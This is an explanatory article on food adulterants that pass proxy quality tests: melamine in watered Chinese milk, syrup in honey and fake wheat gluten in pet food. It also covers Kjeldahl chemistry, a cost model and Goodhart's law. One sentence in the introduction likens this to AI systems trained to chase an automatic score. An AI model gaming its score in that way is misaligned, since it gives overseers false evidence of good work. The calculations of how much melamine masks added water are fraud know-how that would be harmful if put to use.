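# Adulterants made to pass quality tests: melamine in milk, syrup in honey, and the comparison with AI training

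## What is a proxy test, and how can a worse product pass it?

Suppose someone replaces a quarter of a glass of milk with water and stirs in a little cheap powder that is rich in nitrogen but contains no protein. A laboratory that estimates protein from nitrogen will report the protein content of ordinary milk.

A proxy test measures something that normally accompanies a quality, rather than the quality itself, so a laboratory can measure correctly and still pass a worse product. Food buyers use many such tests, and sellers have beaten some of them by supplying what the test measures while leaving out part of what the buyer wanted. Two cases are especially well documented. Melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, made watered milk in China seem rich in protein until the fraud came to light in 2008. Sugar syrup can pass for honey under a test based on carbon isotopes, the lighter and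 heavier forms of carbon. Researchers in artificial intelligence study a similar problem in systems trained to earn a high automatic score.

### Why buyers rely on proxies

A shopper can see a bruise on an apple, but she can't see how much protein is in a bottle of milk, and she won't learn much about it by drinking the milk. Honey is even harder to judge, since she can finish the jar without finding out whether it contains added syrup. Wholesale buyers and regulators have the same problem with thousands of lots, so they need a measurement cheap enough to repeat.

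Measuring protein directly usually costs more than measuring nitrogen. *Protein Pretense*, a Scientific American article on an earlier melamine scandal in pet food, describes the alternatives to nitrogen testing at the time. Chromatography and ultraviolet methods were expensive and slow, and the laboratory first had to extract the protein by a procedure that differs from food to food. Infrared instruments were quick, and grain inspectors in several countries already used them. But Carl Schulze, who ran a feed-testing laboratory in New Jersey, told the magazine that they work best when a laboratory tests one type of feed repeatedly. An independent laboratory that tests many different products would struggle to recover the cost of setting them up. The Kjeldahl method, a nitrogen test from 1883, suits many kinds of food and protein.

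Chemists also had a decent reason to trust nitrogen as a measure of protein. Fats and carbohydrates, the other main components of food, contain no nitrogen, so chemists could reasonably attribute the nitrogen in unadulterated food to protein. The proxy's reputation comes from how well it works for such food.

Once a trade has a convenient measure of quality, it starts using that measure to set prices as well. Scientific American notes that protein concentrates with higher protein readings sell for more. A seller can therefore gain from a higher reading even when the product would have passed anyway.

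### The terms

An adulterant is a substance that a seller adds to a product, or substitutes for part of it, without telling the buyer. Economically motivated adulteration is done for profit, with no intent to cause harm, which separates it from sabotage. No American statute defines the phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food Fraud and "Economically Motivated Adulteration" of Food and Food Ingredients*. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2009 working definition covers fraudulently adding or substituting a substance to cut production costs or to raise the product's "apparent value". The word "apparent" matters most here, because it allows for a seller who improves only what the buyer can measure. The FDA's current web page, *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)*, also counts leaving out or removing a valuable ingredient. Products adulterated for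 profit can still be dangerous, as when sellers colour spices with dyes that contain lead.

Nobody knows how common food fraud is because, according to the FDA, the people who commit it design it to escape detection. The FDA cites outside estimates that food fraud affects 1 per cent of the global food industry and costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service cites the same dollar range from the Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade body, but pairs it with an estimate that fraud affects 10 per cent of all food products sold. Neither percentage deserves much weight, since they differ tenfold but come with the same cost.

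A buyer needs a threshold to decide whether a reading means accepting or rejecting a product. The threshold can be a minimum or a maximum, and the European Commission's *Methods for verifying honey authenticity* gives examples of both. One proposal sets a minimum of 0.018 grams per 100 grams of honey for proline, honey's main amino acid, because a lower value may mean that someone has diluted the honey with sugar. For mannose, a sugar that can indicate starch-based syrup, experts at a Commission round table agreed on a maximum of 0.02 to 0.04 grams per 100 grams for most blossom honeys.

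Any threshold produces errors. A false positive is a genuine product that the test flags as adulterated, and a false negative is an adulterated product that the test passes as genuine. Chestnut and linden honeys reportedly can contain mannose naturally, so a strict limit on mannose will produce false positives among them. A looser limit reduces these false positives but allows more honey adulterated with syrup to pass.

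A laboratory can estimate both error rates by testing samples whose history it knows. The estimated false positive rate may stay fairly accurate, since genuine honey changes little from year to year. The estimated false negative rate is less reliable, because adulterators can change what they add once they learn how the test works. The FDA says of its own work that people alter their methods in response to past enforcement and to the detection techniques in use.

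Laboratories use two broad kinds of test. A targeted test looks for named substances, such as mannose, while a fingerprint test compares a sample's whole pattern with a database of genuine samples. In the European Commission's assessment, the analyst running a targeted test knows exactly what it measures, but a new adulterant may contain none of the named substances. A fingerprint test can catch adulterants that nobody has thought of yet, but it needs a very large database and may flag a genuine honey from an unusual flower or region because the database holds few like it. It is also something of a black box, because the mathematical treatment of the data determines whether a sample is "sufficiently similar" to real honey. The nitrogen test for protein counts as targeted, but its target is an element found in a great many compounds.

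### Three kinds of cheating

Some sellers start with a bad product and make the defect harder to notice. FDA inspectors found that Valley Processing, an American juice company, was disguising old, contaminated grape juice from its dirty storage by mixing it into newer batches. The company sold the mixture to school lunch programmes.

Other sellers dilute their product only as far as the test allows. Milk varies between herds and seasons, so a sensible dairy sets its minimum standard somewhat below the average, and a farmer with rich milk can water it down to that minimum. Similarly, the European Commission says the standard carbon isotope test for honey detects cane or maize syrup only from about 7 per cent upward, so a seller can add 5 per cent and still pass. The test's tolerance limits how much sellers can gain this way.

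A seller escapes that limit by adding something chosen because the test responds to it. Adding water to milk lowers its protein content, and adding melamine brings the nitrogen reading back up. Similarly, syrups whose isotopes match those of honey can pass an isotope test. The practice does not require a laboratory. Some sellers put extra ice on frozen seafood that they sell by weight, and others dye spices because buyers judge them by colour. This kind of adulteration is the hardest to contain because sellers can replace much more of the real product without failing the test than they could by simple dilution.

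In *Economically Motivated Adulteration in Farming Supply Chains*, Levi, Singhvi and Zheng model farms that adulterate either "preemptively", to make low-quality output less likely, or "reactively", to raise the perceived quality of their output. Adding melamine to milk is reactive by their definition.

### A minimal model

Let q be the real quality of a product, in the units that the test reports. Let a be the amount of adulterant in it, and k the test's response to one unit of adulterant. The reading is then

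m = q + k·a

and the buyer accepts the product if m is at least t. For an honest seller a is zero, so the reading equals the quality, and anyone who checks the test on honest goods will find it perfect.

Suppose that real quality costs the seller c per unit and the adulterant costs d per unit. If he cuts q by one unit, he must add 1/k units of adulterant to keep the reading where it was. He saves c and spends d/k. He also runs a risk, so let s be the expected penalty per unit of adulterant, meaning the chance that someone catches him multiplied by what he would then lose, spread over the amount he uses. The swap pays when

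(d + s)/k < c

A profit-seeking seller replaces the real ingredient with an adulterant when the adulterant, including penalties, costs him less per unit of test reading.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A dairy accepts milk that reads at least 30 units of protein per litre. Each unit of real protein costs the supplier 1 cent, so a litre of unadulterated milk costs 30 cents. A powder costs 2 cents a gram, and each gram adds 5 units to the reading. A cheat who supplies 20 units of protein and 2 grams of powder gets the same reading of 30 for 24 cents, which saves him $600 on a tanker of 10,000 litres. If he has a 1 per cent chance of getting caught and losing $20,000, the expected penalty is $200 and he comes out $400 ahead. At 3 per cent he breaks even. At the 1 per cent risk, each unit of reading from powder costs him 0.6 cents (0.4 for the powder and 0.2 in expected penalty), compared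 with 1 cent from protein.

The example also shows why a stricter threshold can backfire. If the dairy raises its floor to 33, an unadulterated litre costs 33 cents, while the cheat adds another 0.6 grams of powder and spends 25.2 cents. His advantage grows from 6 cents a litre to 7.8. The dairy would do better to use a test that responds less to the powder, which lowers k, or to raise the chance of catching him.

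For honey, q can stand for the grams of real honey in the jar. A syrup that gives the same test result as honey has k = 1, and the seller gains whenever syrup costs less than honey after accounting for the risk of using it.

This crude model assumes that costs rise in proportion to the amount of milk replaced, so if replacing some of the milk is profitable, replacing more is too, until none is left. Real sellers stop earlier because buyers also taste the product and run other tests, and because larger amounts of powder may be easier to detect. A flat fine, however, encourages sellers to add more. A supplier who already risks a $20,000 fine for adding a little powder risks nothing extra by adding more, unless the larger dose is more likely to be detected.

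### Goodhart's law

The general idea is called Goodhart's law and comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by targets for the quantity of money, because some measures of money had moved closely with national income and so with inflation. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart later recalled, in an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a central bank had chosen as its target. He made the point in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the wording that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts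 pressure on it "for control purposes". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart calling it "a throwaway line in a speech".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence and also stronger, since it drops his "tend to". The model supports Goodhart's weaker claim. A protein reading can serve as a target for decades and remain a good measure until somebody finds an adulterant that raises the reading by the same amount for less money than protein does.

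Goodhart's law covers more than this. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional form, a buyer who selects high readings also selects errors that happened to raise the reading. In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the far end of it. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial form, someone else with different aims breaks it. The equation m = q + k·a has no random error and no unusual behaviour at the extremes, so it captures only the adversarial form, and specifically what the paper calls the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In this effect, an agent increases some cause of the metric that the regulator ignored,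 perhaps because it had always been constant. In milk, that cause was the amount of added nitrogen-rich powder, which had been constant at zero.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, selecting for high scores does little harm. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with worse results. In adulteration, the seller creates the discrepancy deliberately, so it doesn't depend on a rare random error.

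A buyer can sometimes correct for cheating. Hennessy and Goodhart examine a model similar to the milk model, in which a statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can inflate their figures at a cost. In a simple version, inflating a figure by an amount a costs c·a²/2, and the rule gives that figure a weight of β. Each person inflates until the cost of inflating slightly more equals the gain, which happens at a = β/c. Everyone inflates by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract it and predict as well as before, and nobody gains from the effort spent on inflating.

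The correction works because everyone in that version faces the same costs and responds to them, which is not true of milk suppliers. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences among agents prevent anyone from removing the bias. A dairy that subtracted ten units from every reading would turn away the farmers who had added nothing.

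## How did melamine make watered milk pass a protein test?

Chinese dairies that bought milk from small farmers and dealers tested it for protein mainly to catch watering, and they estimated the protein by measuring nitrogen. Li Jie, who ran the laboratory of a dairy company in Heilongjiang province, had long opposed this method. She said in the Economic Observer's *The Path to Poison-Free Milk* (2008) that farmers had already tried adding urea, a nitrogen compound, to raise the reading, and she thought the test would only encourage them. Melamine raises the reading more than the same weight of urea does.

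### From milk to a protein figure

In the Kjeldahl method, an analyst first heats a weighed amount of milk with concentrated sulfuric acid to between 360 and 410 °C, usually with a catalyst such as copper sulfate. The acid breaks down the protein, fat and sugar. The carbon leaves as carbon dioxide, while the nitrogen stays in the acid as ammonium sulfate. The liquid turns clear when the digestion is complete.

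The analyst then adds sodium hydroxide, which turns the ammonium into ammonia gas. She boils the mixture so that the ammonia passes through a condenser into a flask of boric acid, which traps it. She titrates the trapped ammonia by adding hydrochloric acid of known strength drop by drop until an indicator dye changes colour. From the volume of acid used, she calculates the amount of ammonia, and so the amount of nitrogen in the milk.

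Ten grams of milk with 3.1 per cent protein, for instance, contain 0.31 grams of protein and about 0.049 grams of nitrogen. Neutralising the ammonia from that nitrogen takes 34.7 millilitres of hydrochloric acid at a common laboratory strength (0.1 moles per litre). If someone has replaced a fifth of the milk with water, the same weight of the mixture needs only 27.8 millilitres.

The analyst calculates protein only in the last step, by multiplying the measured nitrogen by 6.38, because milk protein is about 15.7 per cent nitrogen by weight. Other foods have their own factors, such as 5.70 for wheat flour and 6.25 for meat.

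The Dumas method burns the sample and measures the nitrogen gas released. It is faster than the Kjeldahl method, which takes an hour or more, and it needs no boiling acid. Both methods end by multiplying the amount of nitrogen by the same factor to estimate protein.

Both methods therefore assume that all the nitrogen comes from protein. Chemists call the result crude protein to distinguish it from true protein, which they measure after excluding nitrogen from other compounds. Even unadulterated milk contains a little of this non-protein nitrogen, some of it in urea, but too little to matter to a buyer.

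### What a gram of melamine is worth

Melamine has the formula C₃H₆N₆. Its six nitrogen atoms account for 84.0 of its molecular weight of 126.1, or 66.6 per cent, which IRGC (2018), a risk-governance institute, rounds to 67. A laboratory multiplies that nitrogen by 6.38 like any other:

0.666 × 6.38 = 4.25

So the test registers one gram of melamine as 4.25 grams of milk protein. This figure is k in the previous section's model, the test's response to one unit of adulterant. Urea is about 47 per cent nitrogen, so its k is about 3.

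The Kjeldahl method measures only nitrogen that hot acid converts to ammonium, so some nitrogen-rich compounds would not have worked. It misses nitrate and the nitrogen in some ring-shaped molecules, such as pyridine. It does detect melamine's nitrogen, even though half of it is in a ring. According to Scientific American, the tests in the pet food scandal could not distinguish melamine's nitrogen from the nitrogen in amino acids.

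Barbara Demick of the Los Angeles Times reported that milk dealers preferred melamine to additives such as hydrolysed animal protein because it has no taste or smell (Demick (2009), in *China's Dairy Industry Took Deadly Shortcuts to Growth*).

### Watering a kilogram of milk

The seller had to meet the minimum protein content for raw milk. Health ministry officials gave this as 2.95 per cent when they announced a lower minimum in 2010 (Health24, *China lowers dairy protein amount*, 2010). The *White Paper on China Dairy* (2014) dates the earlier requirement to 1986, so it was in force during the scandal.

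Suppose a dealer has milk with 3.1 per cent protein and mixes four parts of it with one part water. The protein falls to 2.48 per cent. He is short of the minimum by 0.47 percentage points, or 4.7 grams of protein per kilogram. Dividing by 4.25 gives 1.1 grams of melamine. More generally, if w is the share of water and x the grams of melamine per kilogram,

reading (%) = 3.1 × (1 − w) + 0.425 × x

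The dealer now has five tonnes to sell for every four he bought, at the price of 5.5 kilograms of melamine.

He can add only so much melamine, because a litre of water at 20 °C dissolves only about 3.2 grams of it. That much raises the protein reading by roughly 1.3 percentage points. The real protein could then fall to about 1.6 per cent, so nearly half of the liquid could be water. Cold milk would dissolve less, and any excess would tend to settle as a white sediment that a buyer might notice.

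Melamine is soluble enough in water that a dose of 1.1 grams per kilogram dissolves without help. The Financial Express' *China's milk scandal* incorrectly reported that it is not water-soluble at all, and that a cheat must first mix it with another chemical such as formaldehyde.

### What laboratories found in the products

The tainted milk made about 294,000 children ill and killed six. Before 14 September 2008, China's quality regulator found melamine in 69 of 491 lots of infant formula, from 22 of 109 producers. Wu, Zhao and Li (2009) report those results in *A Survey on Occurrence of Melamine and Its Analogues*, along with their own tests at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. They found melamine in 87 of 111 samples of formula from Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, including some from the homes of sick children. The median concentration across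 all 111 samples was 1,000 milligrams per kilogram.

Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues at the World Health Organization collected results from many countries in *The Melamine Incident* (2009). The last column below shows the highest melamine levels converted into protein readings, at 4.25 grams of apparent protein per gram of melamine.

| Product | Highest melamine level (mg/kg) | Added to protein reading (percentage points) |
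|---|---|---|
| Infant formula, Chinese regulator | 2,563 | 1.1 |
| Sanlu infant formula, Wu and colleagues | 4,700 | 2.0 |
| Other milk powder, Chinese regulator | 6,196 | 2.6 |
| Liquid milk, Chinese regulator | 8.6 | 0.004 |
| Liquid milk and yoghurt, all countries, Gossner and colleagues | 648 | 0.28 |

The regulator's highest figure for melamine in formula, which Gossner and colleagues attribute to Sanlu, is an alarming dose, but it adds only 1.1 points of false protein. That is about a fourteenth of the reading for a powder that tests at 15 per cent protein. At the median level that Wu and colleagues found, the false protein comes to 0.4 points.

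When a factory dries watered milk into plain powder, it removes the dealer's water along with the milk's own, so the powder has close to its normal share of true protein, plus some melamine. The dairy lost more from the watering than any other buyer because it had paid for water. Formula manufacturers also add sugars and oils to the milk. If they decide how much to add from a false protein reading, the formula will have too little protein. Wu and colleagues say this is how the formula came to have little protein and a lot of melamine, but they measured only the melamine.

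We also can't work out from these levels how much any one supplier cheated. A dairy pools milk from many sources, so 1.1 points of false protein could come from many suppliers adding a little or from a few adding as much as would dissolve. The Chinese liquid milk contained only 8.6 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, which adds 0.004 percentage points to the reading. Nobody would have bothered to add so little on purpose, so it more likely got there when somebody mixed tainted milk with a large amount of clean milk.

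Solubility doesn't limit how much melamine can be added to dry products. Gossner and colleagues cite a Chinese rice protein concentrate for animal feed that contained 21,000 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, enough to raise its measured protein content by more than 8 percentage points.

### The powder

Dealers usually bought "protein powder" rather than pure melamine. Wu and colleagues analysed 56 unlabelled adulterant samples from milk collecting stations, where small farmers brought their milk for resale to the big companies, and found high concentrations of melamine in 31 of them. Fifteen of those 31 averaged about 18 per cent melamine, and the richest contained more than 30 per cent.

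Much of the rest may have been filler. Prosecutors said that one powder, sold in Xingtang county, Hebei, combined melamine with maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate made from starch. Maltodextrin contains no nitrogen, so it doesn't raise the protein reading, but it replaces some of the solids that watered milk lacks.

A court found that the milk dealer Geng Jinping put 434 kilograms of protein powder into more than 900 tonnes of milk that he sold to Sanlu, according to Beijing Review's *China Court Upholds Death Sentences in Milk Scandal* (2009). His average dose was therefore less than half a gram per kilogram. If his powder was 18 per cent melamine, it raised the protein reading by less than 0.04 percentage points. Even pure melamine at that dose would have added only 0.2 points, enough to hide about 7 per cent water. To hide the 20 per cent in the worked example, he would have needed about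 6 grams of the weaker powder per kilogram, roughly twelve times his average. He may have used a stronger powder or saved it for his worst deliveries, but his average dose was too small to hide 20 per cent water.

The total volume of powder was still large. The court found that Zhang Yujun, the biggest producer, made 775 tonnes and sold more than 600. At Geng's average dose, 600 tonnes would be enough for about 1.2 million tonnes of milk. The Economic Observer puts China's milk output in 2006 at 30 million tonnes, so Zhang's powder could have gone into about 4 per cent of a year's milk.

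People bought the powder because it raised the protein reading for less money than milk did. Zhang's 600 tonnes brought in 6.83 million yuan, or $998,000, according to eFeedLink (2009), which is no more than $1.66 a kilogram. Demick reports that the sellers in Xingtang took $180,000 for 110 tons, almost the same price, and that Sanlu paid farms less than 7 cents a pint for milk. At 7 cents a pint, a gram of real protein from milk cost about 0.46 cents. A gram of apparent protein from even the weak powder, with 18 per cent melamine, cost about 0.22 cents, less than half as much, before counting the risk of getting caught.

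### Fat and the other tests

Water dilutes more than the protein in milk. *Raw Milk* (2010), a standard from China's Ministry of Health, also sets minimums for fat (3.1 per cent), density and non-fat solids, and a permitted range for the freezing point. Milk with 3.6 per cent fat has only 2.9 per cent once added water makes up a fifth of the mixture, and melamine doesn't replace the lost fat.

Hao Xin and Richard Stone reported in Science in November 2008 that the adulterators kept the melamine suspended with an emulsifier, a substance that holds together things that would otherwise separate. The emulsifier also raised the fat reading, so one preparation could get watered milk past both the protein and fat tests. An emulsifier would have mattered most to someone using more melamine than the milk could dissolve, or making a concentrate to stir in later. For a small dose, its effect on the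 fat reading may have been the better reason to use it.

The freezing point is harder to fix. Normal milk freezes a little above −0.55 °C because of the sugar and salts dissolved in it. Adding 20 per cent water would raise that to around −0.42 °C, well outside the range in the 2010 standard. The melamine in the worked example would lower it again by less than 0.02 °C. Maltodextrin would lower it very little per gram because its molecules are large.

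### Who added it

Most accounts, including that of Gossner and colleagues, place the adulteration at the collecting stations. The food-safety scientist Chen Junshi calls the station "the crime site" and adds that no single government agency had clear responsibility for the many private stations (Chen 2009, *What Can We Learn from the 2008 Melamine Crisis in China?*). *Checking into China's Cow Hotels*, a study of dairy policy after the scandal, names traders as well as the stations.

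Other accounts blame farmers. The Financial Express says farmers watered their milk and added the melamine themselves. Demick describes farmers who had borrowed to buy cows and then, from 2006, faced soaring feed costs while price controls and competition held milk prices down. Some slaughtered their animals, and others watered their milk and hid the dilution with additives. *Supply Chain Issues in China's Milk Adulteration Incident* (Gale and Hu, 2009) puts more weight on the buyers, whose intense competition for raw milk in 2007 strengthened the incentive to cheat.

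The physical evidence points to the stations, where investigators collected the mixtures that Wu and colleagues tested. But the two versions can both be true. DW describes Geng as a middleman who mixed powder into milk that farmers had already watered down. If a farmer added water on his own, the middleman who bought the milk had a reason to raise its protein reading before selling it to a dairy. A farmer near Shijiazhuang said in a press story on the Food Poison Journal blog that "every milk-collection center bought a lot of melamine". He had an interest in blaming the centres, but the size of Zhang's sales makes his claim easier to believe.

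It is less clear whether Sanlu itself added melamine to its formula, as some popular accounts say. In samples from Gansu province, Wu and colleagues found an average of 1,674 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in Sanlu formula and 4 in other brands. But Sanlu's average could also have been that high if it bought heavily from dealers who used powder. The chemical evidence is also consistent with melamine being added at the stations, because two by-products of its manufacture, ammeline and ammelide, appear in similar proportions in the formula and in the station mixtures. This doesn't prove it, since a factory could have bought the same kind of melamine.

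The case against Sanlu as a seller is much stronger. The NZ Herald reported that the company made 904 tonnes of tainted formula between 2 August and 12 September 2008 and sold 813 tonnes. Several Sanlu executives went to prison, including the former manager of its raw milk department. Li Fangping, a lawyer for victims' parents, told DW that production at Sanlu had gone on for years and that the food-safety authorities had failed in their duty.

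### Did it take a chemist?

Wang Shiping, a food scientist at China Agricultural University, argues in ChinaFile's *Food in China* that neither farmers nor an average technician could have come up with the idea. He says the scheme required familiarity with the Kjeldahl method and knowledge of the protein content and chemical properties of various additives. The Xingtang case supports him, since prosecutors identified a local chemist, Zhang Yanjun, as the creator of that powder. The emulsifier also supports him if it was chosen for its effect on the fat test.

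Li Jie's farmers complicate this view. They had raised the protein reading of milk by adding urea, an ordinary fertiliser. Somebody first had to understand the test, but the basic trick was then simple enough to pass along. Choosing melamine took more knowledge, because the substance had to register in the test, dissolve, and escape notice by taste and smell. The Asian Wall Street Journal's *China milk was tainted for years* (2008) reports that some additive makers switched to melamine after the big dairies discovered earlier powders, which suggests that the makers were paying attention to what laboratories could detect.

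Their customers did not need to know any of this because they bought the powder ready-made. Farmers and food producers said the salesmen had told them it was harmless.

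## Was the trick known before 2008, and how did it come to light?

The salesmen who called protein powder harmless were repeating what much of the feed trade already believed. Chinese feed makers had used melamine for years to fake a higher protein content. IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) describes the practice as something of an open secret. News outlets had reported it by the spring of 2007.

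### Melamine in animal feed

Researchers had earlier tested melamine as a legitimate feed ingredient. Microbes in the stomach of a cow or sheep can build protein from simple nitrogen compounds, so in the 1960s and 1970s scientists looked for cheap ones to put in feed. Melamine did badly, according to *Melamine*, a review chapter from Italy's Università Cattolica. A study published in 1966, four decades before the milk scandal, had already shown how melamine kills. Sheep weighing 35 kilograms tolerated 7 grams a day, but at more than 10 grams they developed crystals in their urine and died. A 1978 trial in steers found that melamine could not supply enough ammonia for the microbes to make protein at their full rate.

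Tainted feed had reached Europe by 2003. Between November of that year and September 2006, 300 to 400 young Iberian pigs fell ill on five farms in western Spain, and veterinarians found crystals in the kidneys of those they examined. *Nephrotoxicosis in Iberian piglets subsequent to exposure to melamine and derivatives*, which attributed the illness to melamine and related compounds, was not published until 2009.

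Pets began dying in Asia in 2004. Gossner and colleagues mention an outbreak of kidney failure in South Korea, while Food Packaging Forum's *Melamine* (2024) counts at least 6,000 dead cats and dogs in Southeast Asia and traces the food to a factory in Thailand. It took about three years to connect these deaths with melamine. Gossner and colleagues cite a 2007 veterinary paper whose title already links the 2004 outbreak to melamine, although Food Packaging Forum says the connection took four years.

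### The pet food recalls of 2007

The illness reached North America in wheat gluten, a protein concentrate made from flour. Menu Foods, a Canadian company that made pet food for many brands, had switched to a new supply from China. It produced the contaminated food between 3 December 2006 and 6 March 2007, and the FDA received its first report of a sick animal on 28 February, according to *Can North American animal poison control center call data provide early warning*, a later study of the outbreak.

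Menu Foods announced a recall on 16 March. Mace (2009), in *A case study of melamine as a counterfeit food product additive*, writes that the company had confirmed melamine by then, but the laboratory dates in dvm360's *The pet food recall* put the discovery six days later. An FDA laboratory in Kansas began a broad chemical search on 17 March. On 22 March a second FDA laboratory and one in California found melamine. A New York laboratory reported a different poison, aminopterin, the next day, but the other two could not find it. On 2 April investigators established that the "gluten" was wheat flour.

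In one lot of this flour, melamine and three related compounds made up almost 18 per cent of the weight, according to the chapter *Melamine*. If a nitrogen test registered all of their nitrogen, they would add about 53 percentage points to the protein reading, compared with the roughly 10 per cent protein in ordinary flour. Unlike the milk dealers, who watered down real milk, the gluten sellers had replaced their product altogether. They also had a reason to keep adding more of these compounds, since a higher protein reading meant a higher price.

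Nobody knows how many animals died. Menu Foods and other companies recalled more than 54 million cans and pouches, and one survey confirmed 424 cases, two thirds of them cats, according to *Evaluation of a novel syndromic surveillance system*. *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed* puts the reported deaths at about 1,950 cats and 2,200 dogs. Owners' reports will include some animals that died of other causes, and a survey of confirmed cases will miss animals that no laboratory examined.

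Buyers had accepted the flour as gluten. When cats fell sick, chemists had a reason to look for something other than nitrogen, and they found the melamine in only five days.

The recalls made the method public in China as well. IRGC cites a New York Times article of 30 April 2007 headlined "Filler in Animal Feed Is Open Secret in China". Ji Denghui, who managed a chemical company in Fujian province, told reporters that many firms bought melamine scrap to make feed. "If there's no accident, there won't be any regulation," he said. The same month, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the country had banned melamine in food, though it still disputed that melamine had killed the pets.

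Jiang Weisuo, who worked for a dairy company in Shaanxi province, had warned about milk too. In 2005 and 2006 he complained to regulators and dairies that competitors were putting unauthorised substances in their milk. State television broadcast footage of the adulteration, but the provincial quality bureau said it could find no evidence of wrongdoing.

### Did the fake formula of 2004 make things worse?

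In 2004, 13 babies died in China after drinking infant formula made from starch and sugar. Neither ingredient contains nitrogen, so a Kjeldahl test would have exposed the formula. The government responded with strict nutrition requirements, and IRGC argues that these backfired. Protein was expensive, so manufacturers turned to melamine as a cheaper way to appear to comply.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. IRGC relies on a Reuters story and an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, and it does not say which requirement changed or by how much. The timing also fits the argument poorly. China had set its minimum protein content for raw milk in 1986, and contaminated pig feed was already in Spain in 2003. Most accounts also blame the melamine on dealers selling raw milk, which the new formula rules did not directly cover.

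The rules could still have mattered indirectly, but at most by spreading a trick that feed makers were already using. A formula maker under more pressure to meet a protein standard might have tested its dealers' milk more often or paid more for milk that passed, and either would have made adding powder more attractive. Showing that this happened would require purchasing records from before and after 2004.

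### From the first complaints to the recall

The dates below come mainly from Gossner and colleagues and from Chinese official statements and press reports of the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Parents complain to Sanlu about sick babies, some with discoloured urine |
| 1 May 2008 | The first child dies |
| 16 July | Gansu province tells the health ministry that a hospital has seen a rise in kidney disease among babies, most of whom drank Sanlu formula |
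| 2 August | Sanlu's board discusses the melamine and decides to withdraw stock from wholesalers; Fonterra, the New Zealand company that owns 43 per cent of Sanlu, learns of the problem |
| 8 September | New Zealand's government alerts Beijing |
| 9 September | The Shanghai Daily reports that 14 infants in Gansu have kidney stones; Shijiazhuang, Sanlu's home city, reports the matter to its province |
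| 11 September | A Shanghai newspaper names Sanlu |
| 12 September | The official count stands at 432 cases and one death; Sanlu admits the contamination |
| 16 September | The national quality regulator names 22 formula makers with contaminated products |

Accounts differ on when Sanlu learned of the melamine. Chinese authorities told the World Health Organization (WHO) that the company had detected it in June. In another account, Sanlu ordered outside tests in May, and the laboratories did not find melamine until 1 August. If so, they took about ten weeks to find a compound that American chemists had found in five days the year before, in animals with the same kind of kidney failure.

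Difficulties with chemical testing explain little of the delay that followed. Sanlu informed the city government in August, but the city didn't tell the province until September. Fonterra said it had pressed for a public recall and that local officials had refused. The Beijing Olympics opened on 8 August, and IRGC cites a newspaper report that the government had ordered the media to suppress bad news, including health scares, during the Games. The central government denied this. Sanlu kept selling tainted formula through those weeks. It eventually recalled about 9,000 tons of powder, and the authorities seized more than 2,000 tons from a warehouse.

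The adulteration came to light because babies drank enough melamine to develop stones, and parents and doctors noticed that the sick ones drank the same brand. The protein test played no part in the discovery. If dealers had used a harmless powder with as much nitrogen, it would have made no one ill, and they might have gone on selling watered milk for years.

By 1 December 2008, after doctors had screened 22.4 million people, the health ministry had counted 294,000 cases, 51,900 hospital admissions and six deaths. Gossner and colleagues think there were probably many more cases. In one group of 2,085 screened children, 348 had stones but only a quarter had symptoms, so many affected children elsewhere may never have seen a doctor. Melamine-tainted products reached 47 countries.

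### Why infants suffered most

Melamine is not very poisonous in a single dose. The lethal dose for rodents is about the same as that of table salt. The body barely breaks melamine down and excretes half of it in about three hours, nearly all in the urine.

Melamine starts to cause harm when it becomes concentrated enough in the urine to crystallise. In the Chinese children, it formed stones with uric acid, a normal waste product that infants have in higher concentrations than adults. Stones in the kidneys or urinary tract can block the flow of urine and cause the kidneys to fail. In the American pets, melamine crystallised with cyanuric acid, another compound in the fake gluten. When researchers fed either compound alone to pigs and fish, it did little harm, but the same doses of both together caused kidney failure.

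In December 2008, experts convened by WHO calculated a tolerable daily intake for melamine from studies of bladder stones in rats. They started from 35 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, a cautious estimate of the dose that would cause stones in an extra one in ten rats. They divided this by 200 to allow for differences between species, differences between people, the sensitivity of infants and gaps in the data, and rounded the result to 0.2 milligrams per kilogram.

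Infants who drank the most contaminated brand took in an estimated 8.6 to 23.4 milligrams per kilogram a day, or about 40 to 120 times the tolerable amount. The top of that range is two thirds of the rat dose, which leaves a safety factor of 1.5 instead of 200. Adults who consumed adulterated products took in only 0.8 to 3.5 times the tolerable amount because milk was a small part of their diet, while many infants had nothing but formula. In one study of 25 children with stones, the typical child had drunk contaminated formula for eight months. Another study, in Hangzhou, found a higher risk among children who drank little water, which fits with stones forming in concentrated urine.

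Most of the victims came from poor rural areas, where families could not afford the much more expensive foreign brands, according to IRGC.

The slow build-up also helped the sellers. A powder that made babies ill after one bottle would have exposed them within days.

### Why the weakness stayed open

Laboratories kept relying on the Kjeldahl method partly because it worked on unadulterated milk, and more than a century of routine checks had given them little reason to doubt it. It could also catch simple watering, and it would have caught the starch formula of 2004. But this doesn't fully explain why they still relied on it after the 2007 pet food recalls, which publicly showed that adding melamine could inflate its protein readings.

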